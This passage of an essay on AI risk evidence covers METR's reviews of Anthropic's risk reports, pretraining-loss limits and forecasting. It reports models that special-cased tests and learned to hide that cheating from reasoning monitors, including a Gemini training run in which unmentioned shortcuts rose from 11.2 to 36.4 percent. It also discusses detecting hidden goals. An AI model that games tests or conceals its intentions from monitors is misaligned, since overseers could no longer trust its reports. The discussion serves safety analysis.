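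METR published its assessment of this argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

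METR agreed that the risk was low mainly because Jurkovic and colleagues thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to safeguards or training. Limited capability is a good reason for calling a particular model safe, but it is also what developers are working hardest to change, so the argument may not cover the next model.

An earlier review shows that a conclusion can be right even when the evidence given for it is poor. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, relying partly on a survey of how people at the company used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence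 alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

Interpretability might eventually provide more direct evidence, since a researcher who can read a model's internal state doesn't have to rely on how it behaves in a test. According to Lindsey's December 2026 statement of priorities for Anthropic's interpretability team, the company already uses monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. But the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

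The value of a clean reading depends on how often the tool detects real problems. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden goal and the tool never raises a false alarm. If it detects 90 percent of hidden goals, a clean reading lowers the probability of one from 10 percent to about 1 percent. If it detects half, the probability falls only to about 5 percent. Someone therefore has to measure the detection rate, and may have to measure it again for each new model, because findings about one network often don't hold for another.

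Cotra thinks these difficulties affect the whole field. Companies publish scores on tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the model to do well on those tests. Cotra also points out that companies don't usually make structured claims about risk that an outsider could verify or refute, which makes the companies hard to audit.

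### Loss as a limit on development

Safety rules can avoid vague verdicts by using a number that every developer already measures. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss. Developers would agree on shared limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One such milestone might be developing a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

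Extrapolating from recent models, Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* that Pachocki wrote that major capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to emerge below about 0.8. He also wrote that he didn't know what the next capabilities would be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A limit based on this estimate would therefore attach a precise number to a vague claim that something important happens there.

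A precise limit can be reasonable even if the reason for it is vague. Road speed limits are round numbers, but drivers can tell whether they are breaking them. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objected to using it as the basis for a limit.

Kaplan's best-supported objection is that loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but very different abilities. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

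Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's abilities and no upper bound. A low loss is good evidence that a model can do certain things, but a safety limit requires inferring from a high loss that a model cannot do dangerous things. "Lower loss goes with greater ability" may be a lasting generalisation about pretraining without supporting that inference.

The other two objections concern how developers would respond, much as Lucas's critique concerns how people respond to economic policy. A limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own. Developers could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. If OpenAI's methods kept improving at the 2026 rate during a one-year freeze at a loss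 of 0.76, its first model afterwards could have a loss of about 0.60. OpenAI would then have skipped Pachocki's window, and nobody would have studied a model inside it.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) raise this problem too in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, and add that developers could cheat. A model that gives zero probability to the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen et al. also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

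Loss per token is also not directly comparable between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Anthropic would therefore reach a per-token limit sooner. OpenAI researchers replied that the adjustment is easy, and it probably is, since developers could measure loss per character of a shared text instead.

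Despite their criticisms, Larsen and colleagues think a limit on loss would be better than nothing, because it would delay some progress and create a standard that people could improve. Larsen and colleagues still prefer other ways of slowing development. Davidmanheim thinks loss after pretraining is harder to manipulate than most plausible measures, but that a rule covering only pretraining is not enough. Kaplan would combine several measurements. Faisal describes the proposal as including an index of capability after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitors, a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and auditors who work inside the companies.

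This is a sensible response to the evidence, but it has drawbacks. Developers can measure loss, a single number, before reinforcement learning begins. An index of the finished model's abilities is only available later, and it depends on the model performing as well as it can in the tests.

### Warnings that came before the data

Qualitative claims are most useful to safety when there is nothing yet to measure. Someone who understands how a system would work can identify its hazards before anyone builds it. If companies had to wait for a reliable failure rate before acting, they would get their first data on a serious failure only after it had harmed people.

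One example is the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. A monitor can read this reasoning and flag a model that plans to cheat, for instance by special-casing the tests meant to check its code. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI warned against penalising such reasoning during training. In their experiments, a model under strong pressure of this kind learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating.

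Google then made the mistake by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, describes a training run that wrongly applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

The earlier work predicted the direction of this change but not its size. Meehl argued that a correct direction is often weak evidence, but this prediction deserves more credit because the obvious guess was that penalising discussion of shortcuts would reduce shortcuts. The easiest number to measure was also misleading, since a manager who saw only the 61 percent fall could have concluded that the model was becoming more honest.

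Google gave the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A company can adopt that policy knowing only that the hidden share would rise, without knowing whether it would double or triple. But how far to trust the monitor depends on the size of the rise. A monitor that relies on the model mentioning its shortcuts would miss about one in nine shortcuts at the first rate and more than one in three at the second. Google's figures come from a single accident, so they are a poor guide to how much another model would hide.

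The main weakness of qualitative warnings is that they are easy to produce. In an afternoon, a thoughtful person can list dozens of ways a model could go wrong, and no company can guard equally against all of them. People also remember the warnings that came true better than the ones that didn't, as they do with the predictions of scientific theories.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) is an attempt to improve on this by introducing a way to measure the pressures that make some traits of a model more common during reinforcement learning. The researchers note that qualitative arguments currently dominate discussion of this subject, and they hope measurements will give people common ground for testing them. If this works, a company could compare the size of several predicted hazards and deal with the largest first.

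### Precise answers from an outdated fit

A number can be worse than a vague warning if people plan around it after it has stopped being true. Suppose a government wants to know in November 2026 how long it has before an OpenAI model reaches Pachocki's window. The answer depends on which part of the record the government fits, because the trend in OpenAI's losses broke in February.

| Rate at which loss falls | From 0.761 to 0.70 | From 0.761 to 0.68 |
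|---|---|---|
| 0.022 a year (the trend until February 2026) | 2.8 years | 3.7 years |
| 0.04 a year (the average since GPT-4) | 1.5 years | 2.0 years |
| 0.156 a year (the trend since February 2026) | 5 months | 6 months |

An official with the old fit might plan to finish a new system of oversight in two and a half years, and be two years late. The usual margin of error wouldn't have helped, because it measures how far the points scatter around a line and is valid only if the line continues. Kelvin's range for the age of the Earth failed in a similar way. The weaker claim that loss will keep falling is true in every row, but the official can't use it to decide whether to hurry. The most defensible forecast is a range from about five months to nearly four years, and a cautious government would prepare for the early end. Even five months may be too late, because OpenAI has an unreleased model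 with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra.

Rules can also preserve an outdated fit long after researchers have dropped it. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold made sense if training computation was a good guide to ability. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that many countries' rules rested on this assumption while companies were turning to other ways of improving models, such as having them reason for longer when used. The 2023 rule would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced.

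Caputo was only partly right about the reasons. He cited growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall", but in 2026 OpenAI's pretraining improved faster than before. This doesn't undermine his general warning that a limit on one input misses progress from other sources.

More data doesn't always show whether a threshold has been crossed, either. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. In November 2026, METR reviewed whether the models Anthropic had in July had reached it, using a private version of the risk report and a great deal of other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. If experts with that much access can't be sure whether a threshold has been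 crossed, we shouldn't have much confidence in a forecast of the exact month it will be.

### When a claim is strong enough to act on

A decision-maker needs only as much precision as could change the decision. Suppose that a company can pay $2 million for a filter that prevents a certain failure, that each failure does $1,000 of damage, and that people will use the model 100 million times. The filter is worth its price if the failure rate is above

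2,000,000 / (100,000,000 × 1,000) = 2 in 100,000

After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could still be anything from zero to 30 in 100,000. The filter is well worth using at some rates in that range and a waste at others, so the tests don't settle whether to use it. About 150,000 clean tests would lower the upper bound to 2 in 100,000, and the company could then reasonably do without the filter.

If a precaution has almost no downside, even a claim about the direction of an effect can be enough to justify it. Leaving a model's written reasoning out of the penalty has almost no downside, so Google didn't need to know how many shortcuts its models would otherwise hide. At the other extreme, if one failure would do $10 billion of damage, the same filter is worth buying at any failure rate above 2 in a trillion. Ruling out such a rate by testing would take about 1.5 trillion tests without a failure.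 No company can run that many, so it has to buy the filter or find a barrier that makes the failure impossible.

A claim is strong enough to act on if the worst case consistent with the claim and its evidence would not change the decision. The conditions the claim depends on must also hold for the system in question, and someone must be able to check them before harm occurs. The claim that newer models fail less usually does not meet the first requirement, because it allows for a new model that is barely better than the last. A failure rate from tests that the model could recognise does not meet the second, however precise the rate is.

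In METR's October verdict, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low, mainly because the July models had limited abilities. But the evidence did not let them confidently exclude a worse case, and their main reason has to be checked again each time Anthropic trains a more capable model.
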